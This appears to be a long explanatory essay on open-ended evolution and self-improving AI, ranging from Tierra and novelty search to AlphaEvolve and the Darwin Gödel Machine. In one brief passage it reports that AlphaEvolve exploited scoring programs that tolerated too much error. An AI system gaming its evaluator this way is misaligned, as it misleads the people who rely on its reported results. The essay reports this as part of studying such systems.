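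Fitness appears to level off partly because a new task can double a program's fitness at once, and a program that repeats the task can earn the reward up to ten times. On a graph that has to fit such leaps, a gain of 35% looks like a flat line, though Lenski's bacteria took tens of thousands of generations to gain 60 or 70%. Wiser and colleagues also argue that at most one of the ten populations' different ceilings could be a true limit. All ten descended from the same ancestor through programs that could survive and reproduce, so in principle any of them could evolve back and follow another's path.

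This is a good reason to distrust claims that a digital world has exhausted its possibilities. However, 83 of the 100 populations stayed below their predicted ceilings, and Wiser and colleagues measured fitness rather than complexity, so their result does not overturn Standish's. Claims of success have the same problem, because a curve that rises for six million steps, like Geb's, may flatten later. Wiser and colleagues warn that activity statistics may mislead too.

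Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil argued in 2018 that no program can fully predict a truly open-ended world, which they define as one whose complexity keeps growing. Anyone can recreate a simulation's state from its program, its starting state and the number of steps it has run. Writing down a trillion takes only about 40 bits, so a trillion steps can add little more than 40 bits to the state's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. They therefore used subtler measures, which count structure and ignore randomness. They proved that if a program could predict the world's development, this would limit how steadily such complexity could grow.

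Researchers would then have no general way to predict whether a world will leave its plateau. They would have to keep running it, which could prove that the plateau was temporary but never that it was permanent. The theorem concerns growth that continues forever, though, so it does not explain why Tierra leveled off so early.

### What the artificial worlds lack

The lack of a goal cannot explain why these worlds level off, because life on Earth evolved without one too. Researchers have proposed several other causes, most of which have been tested in at least one experiment.

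Standish argues that programs in Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and use up its possibilities. Results from Avida support this, since complexity increased when researchers added tasks to the reward list. But complexity levels off again once programs exhaust a list written by people, so later systems such as POET generate new tasks as they run. Ray instead spread Tierra across a network of computers, hoping that programs would adapt to the natural complexity of the internet. But a rich environment helps only if programs can use what it contains. Although Ray's team kept multicellular programs from reverting to single cells under mutation, Standish reports that their complexity did not grow.

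In *Creativity in Evolution*, Tim Taylor puts more weight on how programs interact. He complains that Tierra's programs can affect each other in so few ways that most innovations are "more-of-the-same", such as tighter code. He distinguishes open-endedness from creativity, by which he means evolving ways to sense and use parts of the world that had no effect on the organism before. A system could keep producing successful new variants forever without being creative in this sense.

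Soros and Stanley built a world named Chromaria to test an idea of this kind. They propose four conditions that any open-ended world must meet:

- Individuals must do something non-trivial before they may reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that requirement, as trees made giraffes possible.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
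- Nothing in the design may cap the size and complexity of their bodies.

Chromaria's creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre of a large picture and search for a place to settle. A creature may settle only where the colours it senses are similar to its own, and only settled creatures reproduce. At first the only suitable places are along the picture's coloured border. Settled creatures stay in place, so their bodies become places where later creatures with similar colours can settle. Creatures don't compete with each other, and each one that settles gets a turn to reproduce.

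To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to sense one another. They ran ten worlds with this change and ten without it, each for 50,000 reproductions. In the normal worlds, creatures spread inwards and new colours and behaviours kept appearing, while creatures in the altered worlds never got beyond the starting conditions. The creatures' paths varied about 3.4 times as much in the normal worlds for one border pattern, and 2.5 times as much for the other.

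The experiment shows clearly that creatures can supply each other with opportunities. It is weaker evidence about why other worlds stagnate, because the outcome follows almost directly from the rules, since creatures that cannot sense each other's bodies cannot settle on them. Soros and Stanley did not test the other three conditions in this experiment, and 50,000 reproductions are too few to show whether the normal worlds would eventually level off too.

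A third possible cause is that programs have no way to form new levels of organisation, the way single cells did when they combined into animals. Taylor traces part of the difficulty to what the programmer builds into the world. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine with one part to read a description and build from it, another to copy the description and a third to control the other two. The machine carried a description of all three parts, so in principle it could change any of them. In Tierra, only the copying part belongs to the evolving program. The simulated computer does the reading and most of the controlling, so evolution cannot change how a program's code is read.

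Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational Life* that one new level, self-replication, can appear without a designer. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the two halves. They supplied no ancestor program and no score for selecting among programs, and most of the random strings did almost nothing. In about 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves arose within 16,000 rounds and spread through the population. These programs still depended on a fixed programming language, and they had only reached the stage at which Tierra began, with a replicator that Ray had to write by hand. Getting from there to something like a multicellular body is a separate problem, which no one has solved in such a world.

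The remaining possible cause is a lack of computing power. Geb's 580 million births are roughly as many as one of Lenski's flasks produces in a day, and its small grid could support only one or two species at a time. Channon's two sets of 20 runs took about three years of processor time on the computers of the time. That much processing is easy to get now, so someone could run a much larger Geb for far longer.

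More computing power did not prevent a plateau in *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. In Chan's version, Lenia, the cells change smoothly, and some patterns move, repair themselves and reproduce. Earlier searches had selected and mutated these patterns from outside the simulation. Chan used parallel processors to run a world of 524,288 cells in which the patterns carried their own genes and competed for space. The runs tended to go through a diverse and creative phase before fast-expanding patterns took over, even though the rules starved any pattern that grew too large. Spreading quickly was probably the best strategy under those rules, and a bigger grid or a longer run would not change that.

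Chan suggests changing the physics instead, for instance by conserving mass or limiting energy, so that growth uses up limited resources. Lorantos and Spector (2025) changed the selection rule. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, they favoured patterns that were stable, unusual and unlike those already found. Variety in the final populations was 0.91% higher, and complexity 1.06% lower, than with selection for stability alone. With 50 trials of each method, these differences were statistically significant but far too small to suggest that the new rule would keep Lenia from levelling off.

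## Can a search get further by ignoring its objective?

Rewarding patterns for differing from earlier ones helped little in Lenia, but the same idea has worked much better on problems where the obvious score misleads the search.

Researchers call a problem *deceptive* when a search that follows the score is unlikely to solve it in a reasonable time. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such a problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. Teaching a two-legged robot to walk is deceptive too. If the score is the distance covered, the highest-scoring early robots fall the farthest, and improving the fall does not lead to walking.

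Programmers have tried to get around deception by accepting some steps that lower the score or by preserving variety in the population. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods are still guided by the score, so they fail if it is misleading enough. They proposed searching without the score altogether.

### Novelty search

*Novelty search* rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first has to decide what counts as behaviour. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the place where a robot ended up, so two robots stuck in the same corner counted as alike, whatever route they had taken. The search then repeats four steps:

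1. Copy existing candidates with small changes, run each copy and record its behaviour.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. The average distance to them is the candidate's novelty.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce.

In symbols, the novelty of candidate *x* is

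ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μ*ₖ* are its nearest neighbours. If *k* is 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its neighbours scores 3. One that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25, even if it has moved away from the exit. The archive keeps the search from earning credit for the same place again and again. The exit plays no part in selection, though the program still has to check whether a robot has reached it, or it would not know when to stop.

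Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots steered through mazes by small neural networks. The networks evolved under an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They compared selecting for novelty with selecting for ending close to the exit and with selecting at random. The medium maze had dead ends near the exit. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the exit before it could reach it. They also tried an open version of the hard maze, with two outer walls removed.

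| Maze | Solved by novelty | Solved by closeness to exit | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, opened | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tries on average, while selecting for closeness needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. In a harder test, novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than robots selected for walking distance.

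Novelty search failed in the open maze because a robot could score as novel by wandering outside the walls in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better there, so a failure of novelty search is not automatically a reason to go back to the objective.

### Picbreeder and the stepping stones

Stanley and his students had already built Picbreeder, a search without a fixed objective. Visitors to the website bred pictures much as people breed dogs, choosing one or more of 15 pictures as parents and receiving a new set of altered offspring. They could publish their results for others to continue from. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position, and NEAT altered the networks. Most such networks draw meaningless blobs, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*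 (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that users found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

Many of these pictures came from ancestors that looked quite different. Stanley bred a car from a picture of an alien's face, and the alien's eyes became the car's wheels. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve several Picbreeder images again by scoring each candidate on its resemblance to the finished picture. After 30,000 generations, the results for the skull were still poor. Stanley argues that a better measure of resemblance would make the results worse, because the skull's ancestors did not look like a skull.

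This pattern underlies Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that a search that rewards resemblance to the final result discards stepping stones that don't resemble it. Since nobody can tell in advance which stepping stones will matter, they recommend collecting whatever is new and interesting. Their example is rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although nobody early in the twentieth century had it as an objective. They accept that objectives work well for modest goals, when the remaining steps are already clear.

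The argument is persuasive about distant goals, but examples like these are chosen in hindsight. People trace a successful picture back to its odd-looking ancestors and overlook the many odd-looking pictures that led nowhere. A fixed target also doesn't stop every search method. Evolution failed to produce the skull again when the skull was the target, but Kumar and colleagues trained a network to reproduce it almost perfectly by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections in small steps that reduce its error. However, gradient descent needed the finished picture to copy, so somebody had to discover it first.

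Picbreeder also relied on people to choose the pictures, and people were very good evaluators. They knew what skulls and butterflies look like, and they could recognise a promising shape long before it was finished. A user who noticed something skull-like could then start breeding for a skull on purpose. The site therefore shows what a search can do without one objective shared by all its users, but it doesn't show that a search needs no judge.

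### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not distinguish a graceful walk from a clumsy one that ends in the same place. *Quality-diversity* methods score candidates again, but let each compete only with similar ones. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the highest-scoring candidate found so far with those features. The program repeatedly picks a candidate from the grid, alters it, and puts the result in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

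So a tall, heavy robot can survive even if small, light ones score higher, and one of its descendants may be small and outscore them all. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and Danesh Tarapore used the method to give a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits, sorted by how much each leg touched the ground. After they damaged a leg, the robot tried some of these gaits and in under two minutes found one that worked. A search for the single fastest gait would have discarded nearly all of them.

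MAP-Elites works on a problem that someone else has set, while POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, also generates the problems. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley built it in 2019 around a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross an obstacle course. POET starts with easy, nearly flat ground. From time to time it alters existing courses to make new ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to those least like earlier courses. Each walker trains on its own course, but POET also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

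In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a gait that dragged one knee. Its descendant moved to a course with stumps and had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved it back to flat ground, this upright walker did better than the original, which had stayed there and kept improving its poor gait.

Wang and colleagues then took difficult courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly with the same learning algorithm. The new walkers got stuck, for instance by stopping in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. The researchers also tried training walkers on a series of increasingly difficult courses that led directly from flat ground to the target, but this didn't match POET on the hardest courses either. This is good evidence that training on courses that don't lead directly to the target may be useful. But the comparison favours POET, because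 the researchers chose the test courses from those POET had already solved. A direct method might solve other courses that POET would never reach.

POET's worlds were also limited to courses of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, which could vary only in size and number. A version from 2020 used evolving neural networks to generate the shape of the ground. When the experiment ended, it was still producing new courses that its walkers could solve, whereas the original had levelled off. But every world remained a strip of ground for the same two-legged body to cross, so POET could never have produced a door or a rival walker.

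### What still guides these methods

By the no free lunch theorems, novelty search cannot beat other methods on average over all possible problems. Its success in the hard maze must therefore depend on how well the method suits that maze, so the result does not show that a search can succeed with nothing to guide it.

Stephane Doncieux and colleagues explain part of this fit in *Novelty search* (2019). They argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the *behaviour space*, the set of all behaviours that the designer's description can distinguish. This is useful because behaviours are hard to sample directly. A program can easily pick random settings for a robot's network, but most of them produce robots that spin on the spot or hit the nearest wall. It has no direct way to pick a random end position and obtain a network that leads there, but novelty search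 gradually finds networks that lead to a wide spread of end positions.

Suppose we divide a maze into 2,500 squares, one of which is the exit. If a robot is equally likely to end on any square, it will take about 2,500 tries on average to reach the exit. If we open the walls so that robots can spread over 250,000 squares, it will take about 250,000 tries. In both cases, the search has no information about where the exit is. Its chance of success depends on the share of the behaviour space that counts as a solution, which the designer sets by choosing what to record.

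A bad choice of how to describe behaviour can ruin the search. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, point out that describing a robot's behaviour in a maze by the direction it faces at the end would be useless, since the robot could produce every possible value by turning round at the start.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much the choice matters. In their test, a point starts in one corner of a grid of 100 by 100 squares and has to reach the opposite corner by small random moves. When the search used the point's position as its behaviour, it took about 63,000 tries on average. They then "folded" the grid in two ways, each time treating the two squares that landed on top of each other as the same behaviour:

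- When they folded it along the diagonal from start to goal, the search took only about 27,000 tries, because it no longer explored two mirror-image routes separately.
- When they folded it along the other diagonal, only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million tries. This fold puts the goal on top of the start, so a point that arrives at the goal looks as if it has never left home.

Both folds leave the same number of distinct behaviours, so the difference comes entirely from which squares the designer treats as alike. Irrelevant detail also hurts the search. When Kistemaker and Whiteson added the positions of three other points unrelated to the task, 29 of 70 runs failed.

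Lehman and Stanley had found the opposite in their hard maze, where recording a robot's position 200 times instead of once made no significant difference. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that a robot's earlier positions in that maze largely predict its last one, so recording them adds little information. In the medium maze, the positions were less closely related, and recording eight of them slowed the search. In a star-shaped maze, however, eight positions worked better than one, and Kistemaker and Whiteson could only guess why. They conclude that finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the problem itself. But they also see an advantage in novelty search, because the designer needs to know only which features matter, not which values of them are good.

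The other methods rely on judgements and assumptions of their own:

| Method | What judges the candidates | What the designers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | distance from past behaviours | which differences in behaviour matter |
| Picbreeder | the users' taste | mathematical building blocks that easily produce symmetry and repetition |
| MAP-Elites | a score within each cell | which features define the cells |
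| POET | a score on each course and limits on its difficulty | the kinds of terrain, the walker's body and how to score it |

These methods all worked without selecting candidates for being near a known answer. (The maze robots had sensors that showed the direction of the exit, but selection did not reward them for heading that way.) Every method still had an evaluator and a good deal of prior knowledge. The experiments therefore refute the claim that a search must aim at its goal to reach it, but they do not test the sceptic's first premise, which is about a search with no guidance of any kind. They also leave open who or what should decide what is interesting when no simple description of behaviour is enough. Some later systems use a language model for this.

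Rewarding novelty also produces candidates whose altered copies behave in more varied ways, without anyone having to design for this. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues took robots from the populations, made 5,000 altered copies of each and counted how many parts of the maze the copies reached. Under novelty search, this variety rose and stayed high for all 1,000 generations, even after the robots had explored the whole maze. They attribute this to the least crowded area constantly changing, so that lineages that can easily change their behaviour keep winning. If so, a search for novelty collects stepping stones and also favours candidates that are good at producing new ones.

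### Are networks found without an objective better organised?

Kumar and colleagues went further in 2025 and claimed that a search without a fixed objective builds better networks. They compared Picbreeder's skull network with the copy they trained by gradient descent. Both networks had the same layout and drew virtually the same skull. Each neuron's response can be displayed as a picture, which shows how a network puts the skull together.

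In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves are symmetrical from an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single connection can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any connection distorts the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because ideas that should be separate interfere with one another. They call the better kind a *unified factored representation*.

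Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, and that this limits how well the models can generalise and create. For example, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but got the total of some chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Six answers from an old model are very weak evidence. They acknowledge that such mistakes become rarer as models grow, but reply that a model could behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, as the copied skull was. That is possible, but it means that only inspecting the model's internal workings could settle the matter.

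Even for the skull, the lack of an objective may not have made the difference. Picbreeder's users kept networks whose offspring varied in ways people liked, which clearly favors a network that can open a skull's mouth. The networks also grew from very small ones, which may have mattered. Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent as such, and they allow that some versions of it might do better.

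If the better organisation is real, it should make a network easier to change. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on neural networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. One test uses the V-shaped function *y* = |*x*|. A network built by hand can store the slope once and use it for both arms of the V. The researchers repeatedly retrained such networks to make the right arm steeper and then restore it, without showing them the left arm. These networks kept the left arm in shape much better than ordinary trained networks did, and Picbreeder's networks had a similar advantage with pictures. The protection disappeared when the new slope was too different from the old one. The results suggest that internal organisation matters, but they cannot show that only an open-ended search will produce it,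 because people built some of the networks by hand.

Two other papers from 2026 indicate that gradient descent can produce some of it. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its adjustable connections to random values and trained it in the usual way. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical features. They then repeatedly removed duplicate neurons from densely connected networks, cutting one from 5,477 connections to 343. This also produced clearer features, but only when the network had about the right number of layers for the picture.

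To measure organisation, Do and colleagues changed one connection at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, while their own networks always scored above zero. But the test rewards a network for surviving changes, so even a connection that did nothing would pass. A skull that can open its mouth is stronger evidence of organisation.

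Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to improve a network's internal organisation directly. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress and reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty pushes the first network towards them. Networks trained this way to draw Picbreeder's butterfly had visibly more regular features. In another test, a small language-model-style network learned division in a number system that wraps around at 97. Such networks typically memorise their examples first and learn to solve new ones much later. With the second network's help, the typical run learned to solve new examples in about a twelfth of the training steps, not counting the extra work of running the second network.

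This paper, which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, concludes that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary for good internal structure after all. Its method instead assumes that good structure is regular enough to compress. That assumption is plausible for butterflies and arithmetic, but nobody has yet shown that the method helps a large language model.

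## Can language models tell an open-ended search what is worth pursuing?

Like the open ground outside the maze, any rich environment offers endless trivial novelty. For example, a household robot could keep arranging the silverware in new ways forever.

A common remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the recent change in an agent's success rate at a task. This steers training away from tasks that the agent has mastered and tasks it cannot do at all, because its success rate at both stays flat. But the agent would still be rewarded for rearranging the silverware, since it can learn each new arrangement. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that formulas for measuring interest keep failing in this way, because a search that maximises one tends to find trivial behaviour that scores well. They propose asking a language model what is interesting instead. People often write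 about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned some of their judgement.

### Choosing the next task

OMNI trains an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks. For each task, the program keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one slower to react than the other, and measures progress by the gap between them. Tasks with a larger gap come up more often in training. The program also prompts a language model with what the agent can already do and has it label other tasks as interesting or boring. Tasks it labels boring come up a thousand times less often.

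The researchers tested this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which, for example, a player needs wood before making a pickaxe. They counted 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always fails. If the agent progressed equally on all 105 possible tasks, the 15 interesting ones would take up 14% of the training without the language model and 99% with it. The researchers' second test was in BabyAI, a small grid of rooms where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row.

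The table gives the typical number of tasks learned over ten runs, where learning a task means succeeding at it at least 20% of the time.

| Tasks learned | Random choice of task | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The agent advised by the language model even learned more of the boring tasks, probably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can easily collect seven pieces.

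This was an easy test of judgement, though, because the researchers had made the boring tasks by changing a number and had shown the model examples of how to choose. GPT-3 did about as well as a filter that applied the researchers' own labels. It also handled boring tasks that were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition, but not that it can tell which of two unfamiliar problems is more worth pursuing.

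In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 wrote tasks for an agent, along with code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks this way than from randomly generated ones. But most of the random tasks were too hard (one was to break an egg, then put a potato in the sink and slice the bread), so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by proposing feasible tasks.

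In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also writes the code for each task's world, so the system can vary more than a strip of ground, unlike POET. The model proposes a new task after reading a few related ones from the archive, then compares it with the most similar earlier tasks to judge whether it is interestingly new. This second step helps because the archive soon becomes too long for the model to read at once, and because judging a task is often easier than inventing one. People still instruct the model on what to count as interesting.

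### Interest as expected progress

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. What teaches a person something may not teach a machine that knows different things and learns differently. Current language models also have no special insight into what they are about to learn. It is unclear whether a model trained on human writing could tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas that no person has explored.

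Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as the *compression progress* that a system can expect from further work, a definition that does not depend on human taste. Compression progress is Schmidhuber's older term for the saving made by finding a shorter description of something. For example, a few numbers can replace most of a long table of planetary positions once someone notices that the orbits are ellipses. Schmidhuber had long used the saving itself to measure how interesting something was. The new definition uses the expected saving because a search has to decide where to spend its effort before it can measure the actual one.

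They then ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Suppose a system has examined all explanations of some data up to a complexity of *t* bits, and the last one that shortened the description had a complexity of *m* bits. The chance that a more complex explanation will shorten it further is roughly

2^−(*t* − *m*),

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each extra bit without progress halves the chance, so after ten bits it has fallen by a factor of about a thousand. How recently the last gain came matters far more than how large it was, whereas many existing programs for choosing tasks go by the size of the latest gain.

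The expected gain is also much larger if short programs generate the data than if someone types them at random. By Herrmann and Schmidhuber's formula, it is about 95 times larger when at most 20 bits remain to be saved.

The proof uses the Busy Beaver function to convert complexity into computing time, so most of the times are impossibly long. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs in all, for up to 100,000 steps each. The average remaining progress again shrank towards zero as the time since the last gain grew.

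This is good evidence for the rule in small computing systems, but nobody has yet shown that it helps a learning machine choose its tasks. The rule also needs a record of earlier progress, so it is more useful for deciding when a search should give up than where it should start. Even then it can mislead, since a search that followed it would probably have abandoned the Avida population whose descendants made large gains after a long standstill. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that such late breakthroughs exist, but they are rare under the assumptions of the proof.

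### Evolving programs with an automatic test

A search does not have to predict what will be worth pursuing if it can test candidates cheaply. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) use a language model to propose changes to a program and leave the judging to an automatic test. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop, which is much like FunSearch's:

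1. A person writes a starting program and a second program, the evaluator, that scores any candidate.
2. The system picks some good programs from its archive and asks a language model to improve on them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The best programs go into the archive, and later requests to the language model build on them.

Both archives keep several groups or kinds of program separate so that one early success does not crowd out the others. The language model doesn't change during the search.

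FunSearch's best-known result concerns a generalisation of the card game Set. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid of 3⁸, or 6,561, points without choosing three that lie on a line. The largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can verify the new set by checking its 130,816 pairs. This check doesn't show where a larger set might be. But people had already written the part of the program that builds a set one point at a time, and FunSearch evolved only the rule for which point to try next.

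AlphaEvolve can edit much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the software for training Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small example of an AI system helping to build its successor.

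Others have since used the method widely. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, to study how many ones can fit in a grid of zeros and ones if certain patterns are forbidden. For example, a 3 × 3 grid can hold six ones without any two rows sharing ones in two columns, but not seven. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which beat AlphaEvolve's reported result for packing circles into a square with several language models. One small model fell short at first but overtook AlphaEvolve when given more time. Its circles' radii added up to 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794, so the remaining gains on this problem are tiny.

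The evaluator has to be strict. When the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. But it also exploited scoring programs that allowed too much error in approximate answers.

### Is the evolution doing the work?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares code-evolution systems with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the code-evolution system with the same budget.

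Each comparison included two simple methods, either of which could win. The second simple method also builds on earlier results, so the study is stronger evidence against elaborate machinery than against building on earlier results. The study also found that changing the search space improved the results, and that simple and elaborate methods then found the improvements about equally well. People usually choose the search space when they decide what kind of program to evolve.

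*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) finds that, on mathematical problems, taking a program from partway through a run and tuning its adjustable numbers with a standard method often yields a program as good as or better than the one the whole run produced. Evolution seems to make its important structural changes early and spend much of its later effort on tuning. It also redoes work it has already discarded.

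Repeated sampling from a language model, though, is guided by what the model has learned from an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. A program that typed random characters would hardly ever produce code that runs. The model's prior knowledge may account for most of the advantage in both kinds of search.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's language model mostly changes programs other than the one that runs the search. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* had described a more ambitious program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

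Their system evolves *coding agents*. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions, supplies tools for reading and editing files, and determines the order of the steps. The machine may rewrite all of this software, but it cannot change the language model, the rules of the archive or the way it chooses which agent to modify next. Each round has four steps:

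1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Have a separate language model study one of the parent's failures and suggest a general improvement.
3. Let the parent rewrite its own software to make that improvement.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The formula for choosing parents gives weak agents a real chance. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no offspring is almost as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solves 50% and has nine.

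The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two coding tests, SWE-bench (real problems from public Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also tried three restricted versions. The first always modified the latest working agent instead of keeping an archive. The second kept the archive but had the original agent, not the improved ones, make every change. The third always modified the highest-scoring agent.

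| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

These figures come from samples of each test. On the full Polyglot test, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and asking another model to pick the best. The final SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

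Good's argument depends on improved agents becoming better at making improvements. The version without self-modification, which tests this, gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full machine, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. The difference is evidence that better agents also made better changes. But the evidence is thin because few runs were repeated. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for a restricted one, so the researchers repeated only the full Polyglot run. They ran it three times in all and got similar results.

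The comparison without an archive is less informative than it looks, because that version had to continue from its latest working agent even if the last change had made the agent much worse. A fairer comparison would be to ask the original agent for 80 independent changes and keep the best, like the first of the simple methods above. The researchers did not report such a test.

Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the software evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original. But with two versions of Claude, the software evolved on Polyglot scored only slightly over a point higher than the original, in one case 36.8% compared with 35.6%. Much of the improvement on Polyglot was probably specific to the model used during evolution.

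### Changing how the changes are made

An agent that solves many tasks may still produce weak descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40% but its descendants average 30%, while another scores 30% and its descendants average 45%. The second is the better one to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could do as well as Schmidhuber's original Gödel Machine. But a real system has to estimate the measure by producing descendants and testing them, so it still relies on the same kind of evaluator.

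Recent work on such agents includes *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), whose agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a suggestion for improvement, and the agents could not change it. Its design also relies on the assumption that agents better at their tasks will be better at improving themselves. This is reasonable for programming, since rewriting one's own software is a programming task. But an agent that writes better poems would not necessarily be better at rewriting its own code.

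*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that makes changes, and it can rewrite both. On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them specifically for programming. They also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, where earlier self-improving systems struggled unless people adapted them.

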